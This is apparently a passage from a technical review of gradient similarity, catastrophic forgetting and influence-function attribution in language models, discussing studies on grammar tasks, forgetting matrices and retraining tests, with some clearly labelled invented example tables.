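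Weber and colleagues infer that the model at first processes each grammar task separately and later shares structure between related ones. The growth in overlap only weakly supports this, because the cut-off stays at 0.001 throughout. If all the gradients doubled in size, every parameter with an original entry above 0.0005 would pass. Larger sets also overlap more by chance. Two random sets of 1% of the parameters overlap by 0.005, compared with 0.026 for sets of 5%.

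Selective alignment is better evidence, because a general increase in overlap would not produce it. (The paper labels the plotted quantity as a cosine in one place and an inner product in another. If it is an inner product, longer gradients could account for some of the growth.)

Alignment reflects how fine-tuning would change the model, and a component can have a large gradient without contributing to the current answer. For example, raising a bias that is currently zero might strongly favour the grammatical sentence, so its entry in the differential would be large, but removing it would change nothing. To show that two tasks share processing, Weber and colleagues would have had to switch off components where the tasks align and check that performance on both drops, but they did no ablations.

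The limits acknowledged in the paper concern the data more than this inference. The training and test pairs for each task come from the same templates, so a copy of the model fine-tuned on a task may have learned quirks of the template instead of the grammar. People chose the tasks, and the model may divide grammar differently. The method needs minimal pairs, which are uncommon outside linguistics. The models are small, and none did very well on BLiMP before fine-tuning.

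### Causal tests in larger models

Several later studies address the same question in larger models, but they examine activations rather than gradients. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) used Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained an intervention that makes the model predict a gap in one construction, such as a question, and applied it to others, such as clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked"). The intervention worked much better across filler–gap constructions than on subject–verb agreement, the control.

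In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) looked for the components that handle filler–gap constructions. They patched activations between sentences like those with "who" and "that" above, and measured how much this changed the model's expectation of a gap. In a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, largely the same few attention heads mattered across seven filler–gap constructions. Amplifying the components they identified improved the model's accuracy on grammaticality tests. This is much stronger evidence of sharing than an aligned gradient, yet Weber and colleagues found interference between filler–gap tasks. The two studies used different models and constructions, so they do not contradict each other outright, but the patching result makes it more plausible that tasks with a common mechanism can have opposed gradients. For NPIs,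 Kumon and Yanaka found no single mechanism.

They also patched earlier checkpoints. For embedded questions, the effects had nearly reached their final strength by step 4,000 of 143,000. For pseudo-clefts ("Who the dancer is listening to is ..."), which are about 15 times rarer in one collection of English text, the effects were still weaker at step 10,000. Both constructions eventually used the shared mechanism, which agrees with the inference that sharing grows during pretraining, at least for filler–gap constructions.

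Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) ran the closest counterpart to the original study in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, using the same 67 BLiMP tasks on seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each task, they found the 1% of units (single entries in the layers' output vectors) whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Switching these off lowered accuracy on the task by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for random units. The drop ranged from 0.76 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.91 in a Gemma model.

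They then measured how many of these units the tasks within each phenomenon share. The table shows their averages beside the transfer that Weber and colleagues measured.

| Phenomenon | Transfer, 203-million-parameter model | Shared units, seven larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement | 0.56 | 68.9% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.33 | 40.3% |
| Anaphor agreement | 0.11 | 23.1% |
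| Quantifiers | 0.48 | minimal |
| Irregular forms | −0.97 | minimal |

For the three kinds of agreement, tasks that share more units also show more transfer, as expected if training on one task improves a component that another uses. Quantifiers are an exception. Training on one quantifier task helped with the others almost as much as in determiner–noun agreement, but in the larger models these tasks share hardly any units. This could be due to differences between the models studied, a mechanism spread over more than the top 1% of units, or tasks sharing a descent direction without sharing components. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested each set of units only on its own task, so they did not show that any two tasks both depend on the units they share.

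Overlap between parameter changes can also support the opposite conclusion to Weber and colleagues'. The German article "der" is masculine in the nominative case but feminine in the dative and genitive. Drechsel and colleagues used gradient differences to learn the weight changes that replace one article with another in a given context. They compared the 1,000 most affected weights in six models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. Changes that swapped the same articles in different contexts often affected the same weights. The highest overlap between any two changes averaged 75% to 90%, depending on the articles, compared with 38.9% in a control group where the articles differed. Drechsel and colleagues took this as evidence that the models rely partly on memorized associations with particular articles, because a model following a strict grammatical rule should handle the contexts separately.

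Overlap can support either conclusion because exchanging the same two words produces similar error signals at the output, whatever rule the model uses to choose between them. Drechsel and colleagues applied the parameter changes to the models to see their effects. A change learned in one context often altered the article's probability in unrelated contexts too, though usually by less than one percentage point, since they kept the changes small enough to preserve general performance. Llama, the largest model, showed less of this spillover. The test shows that one parameter change affects several contexts, but it does not identify the components that determine the article.

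## Predicting which pretraining text a fine-tuned model forgets

The gradient cosine between two grammar tasks, which are alike in form, predicts fairly well whether training on one helps with the other. Fine-tuning data and pretraining text usually have much less in common. Jin and Ren fine-tuned models on many different tasks, then measured how much worse each model became at predicting individual pieces of its pretraining text. The first-order formula is supposed to predict exactly this change in loss, so this is the most direct test of gradient similarity so far.

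### A matrix of forgetting

The main experiments use OLMo, a family of open models whose pretraining corpus, Dolma, is public. Jin and Ren sampled 141,876 documents from Dolma, cut into chunks of 2,048 tokens. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on each of 85 tasks, such as translation, summarization, question answering and following general instructions. Each run updated all the parameters for 1,000 steps, with eight examples per step.

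Forgetting here is the rise in a document's log perplexity, its average loss per token. If the loss on a document goes from 2.50 to 2.53, its forgetting is 0.03. A negative value means the model now predicts the document better. The results form a matrix with one row per task and one column per document, with about 12 million entries in total.

Most entries come from a single training run, so they could be largely noise. To check this, Jin and Ren repeated the fine-tuning of OLMo-7B on eight tasks with a different random seed. The two sets of forgetting values had a correlation of 0.94, so at least in that model, forgetting has a stable pattern to predict.

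### Gradient scores against actual forgetting

For OLMo-1B, they correlated actual forgetting with four measures that don't require running the fine-tuned model on every document, two of which use gradients. The first is −f · p, where f is the gradient of the loss on the task and p is the gradient of the loss on the document, both at the base model's parameters. The minus sign makes a high score predict forgetting. The second replaces −f with Δ, the change in the parameters over the whole fine-tuning run.

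Both scores are raw inner products, not cosines, and Jin and Ren reduced the dimension of all the vectors by random projection. The paper does not specify how many dimensions they kept, or how many examples they averaged over to get each task's gradient.

| Measure | Pearson correlation | Spearman (rank) correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words, weighted by rarity | −0.049 | −0.035 |
| Similarity of final-layer activations | 0.021 | 0.017 |
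| Document gradient with weight change | −0.003 | −0.009 |
| Document gradient with task gradient | 0.061 | 0.052 |

The gradient score does best, but a correlation of 0.061 accounts for less than 0.4% of the variance.

These correlations pool all the tasks. If some tasks have much longer gradients than others, pooling could hide a better ranking of documents within each task. A second experiment makes this less likely. While fine-tuning OLMo-1B, Jin and Ren mixed in a batch of pretraining text every 32 steps, a common way to limit forgetting called replay. Choosing the replayed documents by their gradient inner product with the task worked no better than choosing them at random. Favouring the documents that the model had forgotten most in an earlier run did help, so a good ranking would have been useful.

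### Most forgetting follows a few patterns

Jin and Ren then asked how complicated the matrix is. In the simplest case, each task has one number for how much damage it does, each document has one number for how fragile it is, and forgetting is their product. Suppose task A has the number 1 and task B has 3, and three documents have 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04:

| | Novel | Web page | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
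| Task A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Task B | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

A matrix like this has rank 1. Task B causes more forgetting than task A, but the order of the documents, from most to least forgotten, is the same for both. If task B raised the loss on code by only 0.05, multiplying one number per task by one number per document would no longer reproduce the table, and we would have to add a second set of such products.

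In the OLMo models, one pattern accounts for more than half of the variance in the real matrix, and three patterns reach an R² of 0.69. In a matrix of pure noise with 85 rows and as many columns as the real one, each pattern would account for little more than 1% of the variance. So to a large extent, the model forgets the same documents whatever it learns next.

The other patterns are harder to interpret. In OLMo-7B, one of them distinguishes posts on the programming site Stack Overflow, which the model forgets less when it learns summarization and more when it learns certain paraphrasing tasks. Jin and Ren looked for links between document type and the first four patterns in each of two models, and this was the only significant link.

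The low rank does not explain why the gradient scores failed. As Jin and Ren point out, the first-order formula has the same form as their patterns, with one pattern for each parameter of the model. For each parameter, it multiplies a number for the task by a number for the document, then adds up the products. If fine-tuning moved the parameters in roughly the same direction for every task, the formula would also produce a matrix of nearly rank 1. A score that predicted everything except the main pattern could still have a correlation of up to about 0.7.

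Newer models have more complex patterns of forgetting. With 19 tasks, three patterns give an R² above 0.88 for the older Pythia and MPT models, about 0.75 for OLMo-7B and about 0.65 for OLMo2. With so few tasks, three patterns would account for about 16% of the variance in pure noise. The training settings matter at least as much as the model. Raising the learning rate for OLMo-7B from 0.000002 to 0.000005 increased the R² from 0.75 to 0.96, because the model then forgot a lot of all the pretraining text.

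A small experiment with images of handwritten digits suggests why the models differ. Jin and Ren trained networks on digits rotated by between 0 and 90 degrees, then fine-tuned them on new rotations. One pattern explained over 80% of the variance in forgetting when the new rotations were outside that range, but only about half when they were inside it. Forgetting therefore depended more on the new task when that task was more like the original training data. If the same holds for language models, models with broad pretraining have more task-specific forgetting for a measure of relatedness to predict, and OLMo-1B was not the best model for testing such a measure.

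### Predicting forgetting from other tasks

If forgetting follows a few patterns, one can predict it without comparing the task with the documents. Jin and Ren did this with matrix completion, which online shops also use to predict how a customer will rate a product from other customers' ratings. In their matrix, each row is a task and each column is a document. For a new task, they measured forgetting on 30 random documents, then predicted the rest of the row from the rows of other tasks.

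Their best-known result comes from OLMo-7B-Instruct, a version already trained to follow instructions, and concerns its instruction data rather than its pretraining text. They predicted which questions from that data the model would start getting wrong after further fine-tuning. Matrix completion reached an F1 score of 58.16 out of 100, compared with 6.4 for random guessing.

Most of this success comes from identifying which questions are easily forgotten in general. A simpler model that adds one number for the task to one number for the question, and so ranks the questions in the same order for every task, reached 55.81. A learned measure of text similarity reached 55.46. It adapts the method of Jin and Ren's earlier paper, *What Will My Model Forget?* (2024), which uses an inner product of learned encodings, in place of gradients, to estimate how a change in the model's output on one example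 carries over to another.

For actual pretraining text, matrix completion's typical error was 22% lower than the additive model's for MPT and about 4% lower for OLMo-7B, but practically the same for OLMo-1B. Replaying the documents with the highest predicted forgetting still reduced forgetting significantly more than random replay in most of the experiments, which selecting documents by gradient scores did not achieve.

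### Why the gradient scores failed

Something other than the changing task gradient must explain the weak correlation with forgetting. The usual explanation is that the first-order formula describes one small step, while fine-tuning takes a thousand and the task gradient changes along the way. The score p · Δ avoids this problem by using the change that fine-tuning actually made, yet its correlation with forgetting was even closer to zero.

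Noise from the random projection is one possible explanation. If Jin and Ren kept 8,192 dimensions, as Xia and colleagues did for LESS, each cosine would have an error of about 0.011. If all the gradients had the same length, this error would reduce a perfect correlation to 0.06 only if the true cosines varied by less than about 0.0007. Variation that small seems unlikely for cosines between gradients of the same model. It is more plausible for cosines with the weight change, because optimizers like Adam spread the movement over all the parameters. Computing p · Δ without projection for a few hundred documents would show whether this noise is responsible.

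Averaging could also make the task gradient mostly reflect something superficial, such as giving short answers, if that is the main thing the task's examples have in common at the start of fine-tuning. This doesn't explain the failure of p · Δ either.

The remaining candidate is curvature. For a document with gradient p and Hessian H, the change in loss is approximately

p · Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ.

The formula uses only the first term. That term grows in proportion to the size of the change in the parameters, but the second grows with its square, so it takes over if the parameters move far enough. Here is an invented example with three documents:

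| Document | First-order term | Curvature term | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| B | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The first-order terms add up to zero, as they must if pretraining has reached a minimum. They predict that the model will improve on document B, but that is the document it forgets most.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested how well the curvature term predicts the rise in average pretraining loss. They argue that the average gradient is small after long pretraining, so the curvature term should account for most of the average forgetting, an approximation that *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) also starts from. In a 60-million-parameter OLMo model fine-tuned on code, they found that the curvature term usually overestimated the rise in loss. The estimate was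 close at low fine-tuning learning rates and became worse as the learning rate or the amount of pretraining increased.

They also tested whether changing the curvature would change forgetting. They pretrained models with a method designed to find parameters where the loss stays low under small changes to them, and the loss in these models curved less along the direction of fine-tuning. When the models were fine-tuned on code, their pretraining loss rose by about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for ordinarily pretrained models fine-tuned to the same loss. This is good evidence that curvature affects how much a model forgets overall, but it doesn't show which documents the model forgets.

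Curvature might also explain the low rank. Suppose the loss on each document curves about equally in all the directions that fine-tuning on the different tasks moves the parameters. Then the forgetting of a document after fine-tuning on a task is roughly the squared distance the parameters moved, times a constant specific to the document, so the matrix of forgetting has a rank of approximately 1. Jin and Ren offer no theoretical explanation for the low rank, and neither they nor Watts and colleagues tested this one.

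Knowing how far fine-tuning has changed the model doesn't seem to be enough either. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) measured how much the model's predictions on its training data had shifted. On one dataset, larger shifts went with more forgetting of other skills, but on another the relationship was often reversed. Each correlation is based on only six runs.

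### How far a first-order prediction reaches

Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested first-order prediction under more favourable conditions. They fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with LoRA and plain SGD for 40 or 80 steps, and tracked 64 facts that each model already knew. They had taught the model some of these facts earlier, and it had learned the others in pretraining. For each fact they measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the right answer minus the log-probability of the best alternative. The model has forgotten the fact when the margin falls below zero.

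Besides using gradients at the starting point, they nudged the parameters slightly in eight directions, repeated the same training run and recorded how each margin changed. For new small nudges, predictions from these measurements had correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 with the actual changes. But all five of their preregistered predictions about longer-term behaviour missed their targets. Some missed narrowly, such as an average error of 0.060 in the probability of forgetting, where the limit was 0.05. Others failed completely, such as a statistic meant to rank the facts by prediction error, which had a rank correlation of 0.639 on the original data but 0.075 on new facts.

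In the smallest model, the predictions had been checked for parameter changes of up to 0.08, but forgetting a typical fact required a change of about 1.4, or 18 times as much. Random variation between batches alone moved the parameters by about 0.77 in 40 steps, so every run left the range in which the predictions were known to work. With Adam, the effect of a small change stopped being proportional to its size after about ten steps.

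The same thing may not have happened in Jin and Ren's experiments, because they counted any rise in loss as forgetting, and the parameters don't have to move as far to raise the loss slightly as they do to produce a wrong answer. But they trained all the parameters for 1,000 steps, and a first-order estimate that fails after 40 steps of LoRA is unlikely to be accurate in that setting.

First-order measurements can still identify facts that are safe from forgetting. Su and Zhang estimated how much each fact's sensitivity to nudges changes during training and compared that change with the fact's margin. In the test runs, the model never forgot any of the 1,436 facts for which the change was smaller than the margin. Of the facts for which the change was at least 16 times the margin, it forgot 63% at least once.

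### A result in the other direction

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, found that gradients predict forgetting within a benchmark. They gave a model a set of multiple-choice questions, trained it on those it got wrong and checked whether it could still answer the others. Of the other questions, they looked at those whose gradients had a negative inner product with the training set's gradient. The model forgot more of the most negative third than of the least negative third in all 20 combinations of five models and four benchmarks. For example, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot 48.9% of the most negative third and 1.4% of the least negative third on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

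Some of this may be due to gradient length. A question that the model only just gets right has a large gradient, and almost any training could make the model get it wrong. Yang and colleagues could have tested this by dividing by the gradient lengths, but they used raw inner products. They also compared only the two extremes, and all the questions came from the same benchmark as the training data. The result may not carry over to web pages, which have no answer to get wrong and little in common with a medical exam.

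They then froze every parameter in which the two gradients had opposite signs. The Qwen model still learned 168 new MMLU questions, as many as with ordinary training. It forgot none of the 877 questions it had already mastered, whereas ordinary training made it forget 188. This result depends on having the gradients of all the mastered questions. With only some of them, the method reduced forgetting by 59% to 82%.

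Conflicts between gradients therefore contribute to forgetting, but they don't identify particular components. In the same Qwen model, the gradients had opposite signs in 52% of the parameters and the same sign in the other 48%. Their products summed to −1,851 over the conflicting parameters and +692 over the rest, so the overall score of −1,159 reflects substantial cancellation across the whole network.

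### Forgetting and reuse

Jin and Ren's result is evidence against using gradient scores to rank pretraining documents by how much the model will forget them over a whole fine-tuning run. It also limits the shared-descent reading, since the score poorly predicts a document's loss at the end of fine-tuning.

Whether a model forgets a document is a poor sign of whether fine-tuning reused a mechanism the model learned from it. If fine-tuning uses an attention head unchanged, the model may still predict the documents that trained the head as well as before, but it may forget them if fine-tuning strengthens the head too much. A model that learns to give shorter answers may also get worse at predicting long articles, even if the two tasks share no mechanism. Jin and Ren did not study components, so their results cannot distinguish these cases.

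Forgetting is an effect of fine-tuning on how well the model remembers a document, but tracing a behaviour to its source requires knowing how training on the document affected the behaviour. The two effects match only for one small step at the same parameters, and the model learned from the document earlier, when its parameters were different.

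## Tracing outputs to pretraining text, and testing the trace by retraining

Researchers use influence functions to trace a model's output to its pretraining text, by estimating how much each document contributed to that output. To check an estimate exactly, they would have to repeat the whole pretraining run without that document. For models with billions of parameters, they have mostly read the top-ranked documents instead, or measured the effect of one more training step. A recent study of much smaller models removed text from the corpus and retrained the models.

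### Abstraction and word order

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters. It found that the most influential text is related to the output more abstractly in larger models than in smaller ones. Chang and colleagues note that the computation required limited the study to a small part of the corpus and fewer than a hundred outputs.

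They also found that influence fell to almost nothing when the key phrases in a training text came in the opposite order. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The training sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" could have a strong influence on this answer, while "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" could have almost none, although both state the same fact.

This may be because gradients are similar only when both the inputs and the error signals overlap. A sentence that ends in "Warsaw" trains the model to predict that word after reading about Poland's capital, as the query requires. A sentence that begins with "Warsaw" gives the model no earlier words to predict it from and trains it to predict "Poland" instead, so both the inputs and the error signals differ from the query's. Someone who uses influence to find the source of a fact may therefore miss many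 of the sentences that state it.

### Procedures and answers

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked whether models solve simple mathematical problems by retrieving answers from pretraining text or by applying procedures learned from it. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical problems. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, the larger one solved linear equations, and both found the slope between two points. Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each against every answer, including its worked steps.

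The answers came from instruction-tuned versions of the models, so this study is closer than the others to comparing fine-tuned behaviour with pretraining text. But Ruis and colleagues computed the answers' gradients in the fine-tuned models and the documents' gradients in the base models, whereas the formula requires the same parameters for both. They had to assume that fine-tuning needs no curvature correction of its own. They also left out the fine-tuning data, partly because Prakash and colleagues and others had found that fine-tuning mainly enhances existing capabilities. Because the study assumes that fine-tuning reuses existing capabilities to some degree, it is not evidence that this happens.

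Their main finding is that when two problems required the same procedure with different numbers, a document's influence on one answer strongly predicted its influence on the other. This held in three of the four combinations of model and task. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation.

This result depends less on the documents than it may seem. Let f₁ and f₂ be the gradients of two answers and p that of a document. Up to sign, the document's scores are f₁ᵀH⁻¹p and f₂ᵀH⁻¹p. Let C be the average of ppᵀ over all the documents, and suppose their average gradient is about zero. The correlation between the two sets of scores is then f₁ᵀH⁻¹CH⁻¹f₂, divided by the square roots of the same expression for each answer with itself. Many approximations to the curvature assume that C is close to H. If it is, the correlation reduces to

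f₁ᵀH⁻¹f₂ / √((f₁ᵀH⁻¹f₁)(f₂ᵀH⁻¹f₂)).

This is the curvature-corrected cosine between the two answers, and no individual document appears in it. So the correlation mostly shows that two answers to slope problems have similar gradients. That might be because they use the same procedure or because their text looks similar. Ruis and colleagues tested the second possibility with control questions that resembled the problems but required no reasoning, and these mostly showed no correlation. But they also found that the format of the worked steps accounts for some of the effect.

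The content of the top-ranked documents is better evidence that the models draw on procedures. For 16 of the 20 slope problems with the smaller model, and all 20 with the larger one, the top 100 documents included code or mathematics showing how to calculate a slope.

Ruis and colleagues also searched the top 500 documents (the top 0.01%) for the answers themselves. They found the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the 7-billion-parameter model and 30% for the 35-billion-parameter model. They attributed the lower figure to more obscure questions, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened. For the mathematical problems, they found answers only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one.

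An answer can be missing from the top 500 because the method ranked it too low or because the sample of documents didn't contain it. For arithmetic, Ruis and colleagues searched part of the remaining sample and found individual steps for 13 of the 20 problems, though a full answer for only one, so at least some of the relevant text was available but ranked low. For slopes and equations, they found only three steps in total, so the absence of answers from the top 500 is weaker evidence against retrieval. The sample covers only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of what these models read, so the 55% and 30% figures for factual questions do not measure how often influence scores find an answer that the sample contains.

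Individual documents generally had less influence on the mathematical answers than on the factual ones, relative to how much information the answer contained. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models draw on a broader range of text when they reason. But in the larger model, the total influence was slightly more concentrated in the top documents for reasoning than for facts. They think this could be noise, since the top document for the problem with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to that problem.

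Code and programming discussions were also much more common among the most influential documents than in the corpus as a whole. But they were overrepresented among the documents with the most negative influence too, so code evidently has strong effects on these answers, both helpful and harmful.

### Does removing influential examples matter?

Ruis and colleagues tested their method by removing fine-tuning data rather than pretraining data. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on Wikipedia text, then removed the 300 highest-scoring examples and repeated the fine-tuning five times. They measured perplexity on held-out text, where a higher value means worse predictions.

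| How they chose the 300 examples | Perplexity after retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | 22.15 |
| Gradient inner product | 22.45 |
| EK-FAC | 23.05 |

Relative to random removal, removing the examples chosen by EK-FAC did three times as much damage as removing those chosen by the plain inner product. In a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on reasoning and reading comprehension, removing EK-FAC's choices also reduced accuracy significantly more than either alternative. These results are good evidence that the curvature correction helps within a fine-tuning set, but they don't validate the rankings of pretraining documents, where the training run is far longer and the gradients come from two different models.

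Others have had less success even with fine-tuning data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, report consistently poor results in most settings. They blame errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged. More fundamentally, they argue that a change in the parameters does not necessarily correlate with a change in the model's behaviour. If so, even an exact calculation of how a document changed the parameters could be a poor guide to its effect on behaviour.

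### Text that states a fact and text that changes the answer

Ruis and colleagues searched a sample of the pretraining corpus, but Chang and colleagues searched all of it. For each of 5,415 facts, written as a prompt with a correct completion, they retrieved ten passages from the 365 million on which their 8-billion-parameter model had trained. A second model judged whether each passage stated the fact. They also repeated their training-step test, which measures how much one step on a retrieved passage raises the probability of the correct answer.

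| Retrieval method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| Gradient inner product, optimizer-scaled | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| Gradient cosine, optimizer-scaled | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Keyword search is much better than TrackStar at finding text that states the fact, but the passages TrackStar finds raise the probability of the answer more than twice as much. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised the probability by 0.90%, compared with 0.52% for sentences already labelled as stating the fact, so the difference isn't due to keyword search finding the wrong statements.

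The training-step test favours TrackStar, because the effect of a small step at the final parameters is close to what a gradient score estimates. The test also measures what the final model would learn from the passage. A sentence stating a fact the model has already learned has a small gradient, even if the model first learned the fact from that sentence. Chang and colleagues suggest this as one reason TrackStar found fewer supporting passages for the most common facts than for moderately common ones.

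Many of the top passages support the answer indirectly. For the prompt "Disneyland is named after", the top passage described how Gerlaw City was named after Robert Gerlaw. It contains the same relation but doesn't mention Disneyland or Disney. For a prompt about Alemayehu Shumye, who died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a political scientist with the same first name. The model may have no information about Shumye and may be predicting the city from his name. Overall, 62% of the top ten passages contained at least part of the correct answer.

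Some results were noise. For example, one page repeated "English" many times in a notice about available languages, and its high score was probably the sum of many weak matches.

TrackStar ranked supporting passages higher for larger models and for models that had trained longer. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that better models rely more on text that states the fact. They can't confirm this with their data, because they never trained a model without those passages.

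### Removing a property and retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues did train such models, at a much smaller scale. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and removed every sentence in which their filter detected it. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered corpus, both from the same initial parameters. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, then checked whether the most influential training sentences for those questions were among the removed ones.

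Four of the properties are grammatical, and the test questions are minimal pairs, mostly from BLiMP:

- **Existential "there" with a quantifier:** "There are few cars" is grammatical and "There are all cars" is not.
- **Reflexives:** "The boy hurt himself" is grammatical and "The boy hurt herself" is not.
- **Wh-islands:** "Which girls ran?" is grammatical and "Which ran girls?" is not.
- **Polarity items:** "I'm not playing anymore" is grammatical and "I'm playing anymore" is not.

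For facts, the model had to pick the correct answer from several options, such as possible countries for a capital city, under three wordings of the question. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned both names in the fact. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one, unless that name appeared at least 30,000 times in the corpus.

The models were versions of GPT-2. The largest had 356 million parameters and was trained on 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. The tests on facts also used a model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The table shows how removing the sentences affected these models.

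| Property removed | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, filtered model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 1 |
| Polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 1 |
| Wh-islands | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 49 |
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 103 |
| Facts, open-licence corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 | 30 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 | 158 |

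The test of the influence scores uses the questions that went from right to wrong. The last column roughly indicates how many of these changed by chance. The two models were trained on their data in different orders, and if that were the only difference between them, about as many answers should improve as get worse. Almost no answers improved for existential "there" and polarity items, but for facts there were more than half as many improvements as losses. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the improvements to the removal of competing answers. For example, a model trained without sentences about Warsaw is less likely to choose it as the capital of the Czech Republic. That probably explains some of the improvements, but many of the facts that count as learned from the removed text may still have changed by chance.

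The full model got 659 facts right, and the filtered Wikipedia model, trained without the removed sentences, still got 398 of them right. It may have produced those answers from common associations, or the filter may have missed sentences that used other names.

### The influence contrast

To isolate the property, Sindlinger and colleagues rank training sentences by an influence contrast, which is the influence on the correct sentence minus the influence on the incorrect one. If f⁺ and f⁻ are the gradients of the two sentences, then

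f⁺ᵀH⁻¹p − f⁻ᵀH⁻¹p = (f⁺ − f⁻)ᵀH⁻¹p.

The difference f⁺ − f⁻ is the gradient differential that Weber and colleagues used to compare grammar tasks, so the contrast is high for training text that favours the correct sentence over the incorrect one. (What the two sentences share cancels only approximately here, because Sindlinger and colleagues first divide each gradient by its own length.)

Here is an invented example for the query "The boy hurt himself":

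| Training sentence | Influence on "himself" version | Influence on "herself" version | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy hurt the dog. | 0.040 | 0.039 | 0.001 |
| My uncle taught himself to cook. | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| The girl hurt herself. | 0.030 | 0.045 | −0.015 |

Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone puts the sentence about the dog first, because it shares three words with the query. Using the contrast instead moves the sentence about the uncle, the only one with the right reflexive, to the top.

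"The girl hurt herself", in the last row, follows the same agreement rule and could help a model learn it. But it gets a negative contrast because it also makes "herself" more likely, which is the wrong word in this query. The method is therefore biased towards sentences that contain the query's correct word, and may miss text that teaches a general rule.

The contrast made a large difference for reflexives and polarity items, but for the other two constructions and for facts, ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results. This matters because most outputs that someone would want to trace have no obvious incorrect counterpart.

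### How often the scores find the removed text

Sindlinger and colleagues measured precision, the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that contained the removed property. They compared K-FAC, TrackStar and plain gradient similarity, which is the cosine without any curvature correction. To save computation, they ranked a sample of 5 million sentences. These are the results for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens:

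| Property | Questions | Plain gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Polarity items | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Wh-islands | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

For facts, the best precision was 35% with the openly licensed corpus and 26% with Wikipedia. Both are still far above chance, because the sentences removed for all the facts together made up only about 1% of either corpus.

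K-FAC was best for all four constructions, and TrackStar was slightly ahead of it for facts. Plain gradient similarity was the weakest method overall, but it found more than twice as many relevant sentences as TrackStar for wh-islands, so it wasn't consistently the weakest, contrary to Sindlinger and colleagues' description. TrackStar's correction could be part of the reason, because it shrinks the directions that the queries share, and here these may include the construction itself. It can't be the whole reason, because TrackStar beat plain similarity for the other three constructions. The version of TrackStar tested here also lacks its usual rescaling for the optimizer.

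Precision was highest for existential "there", where almost no answers improved by chance, and lowest for reflexives and facts, where many did. Low precision doesn't always mean that the scores are bad, because some of the questions in those last two groups may not have depended on the removed sentences at all.

Sindlinger and colleagues also compared precision for questions that counted as learned from the removed text with precision for questions that didn't. Precision was higher for the learned questions under almost every definition of learning they tried, as it should be if influence tracks what the model learned from. But the gap was small for reflexives and wh-islands, where the method finds matching sentences almost as often when the answer doesn't seem to depend on them. This is expected if the scores mainly detect resemblance.

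### Why keyword search found every reflexive

Keyword search with BM25 reached 100% for reflexives, compared with 30% for K-FAC. It roughly matched K-FAC for wh-islands and did worse than the best influence method in every other case.

The perfect score is largely due to how the test was built. The filter for reflexives removed sentences that contained words such as "himself" and "herself". The two sentences in a pair differ in such a word, so the keyword contrast ranks sentences with the correct reflexive at the top, all of which were removed by the filter. The filter for polarity items also matches particular words, but the sentences in a pair like "I'm not playing anymore" and "I'm playing anymore" differ only in "not", so the keyword contrast finds sentences with "not", most of which contain no polarity item.

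The contrast also hurts keyword search for facts. With "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the shared word "Paris" cancels, and the search matches any sentence that mentions France. When Sindlinger and colleagues searched with only the correct statement, BM25 improved substantially. This removes most of the apparent conflict with Chang and colleagues, who used no contrast and found that keyword search was much better at retrieving statements of facts.

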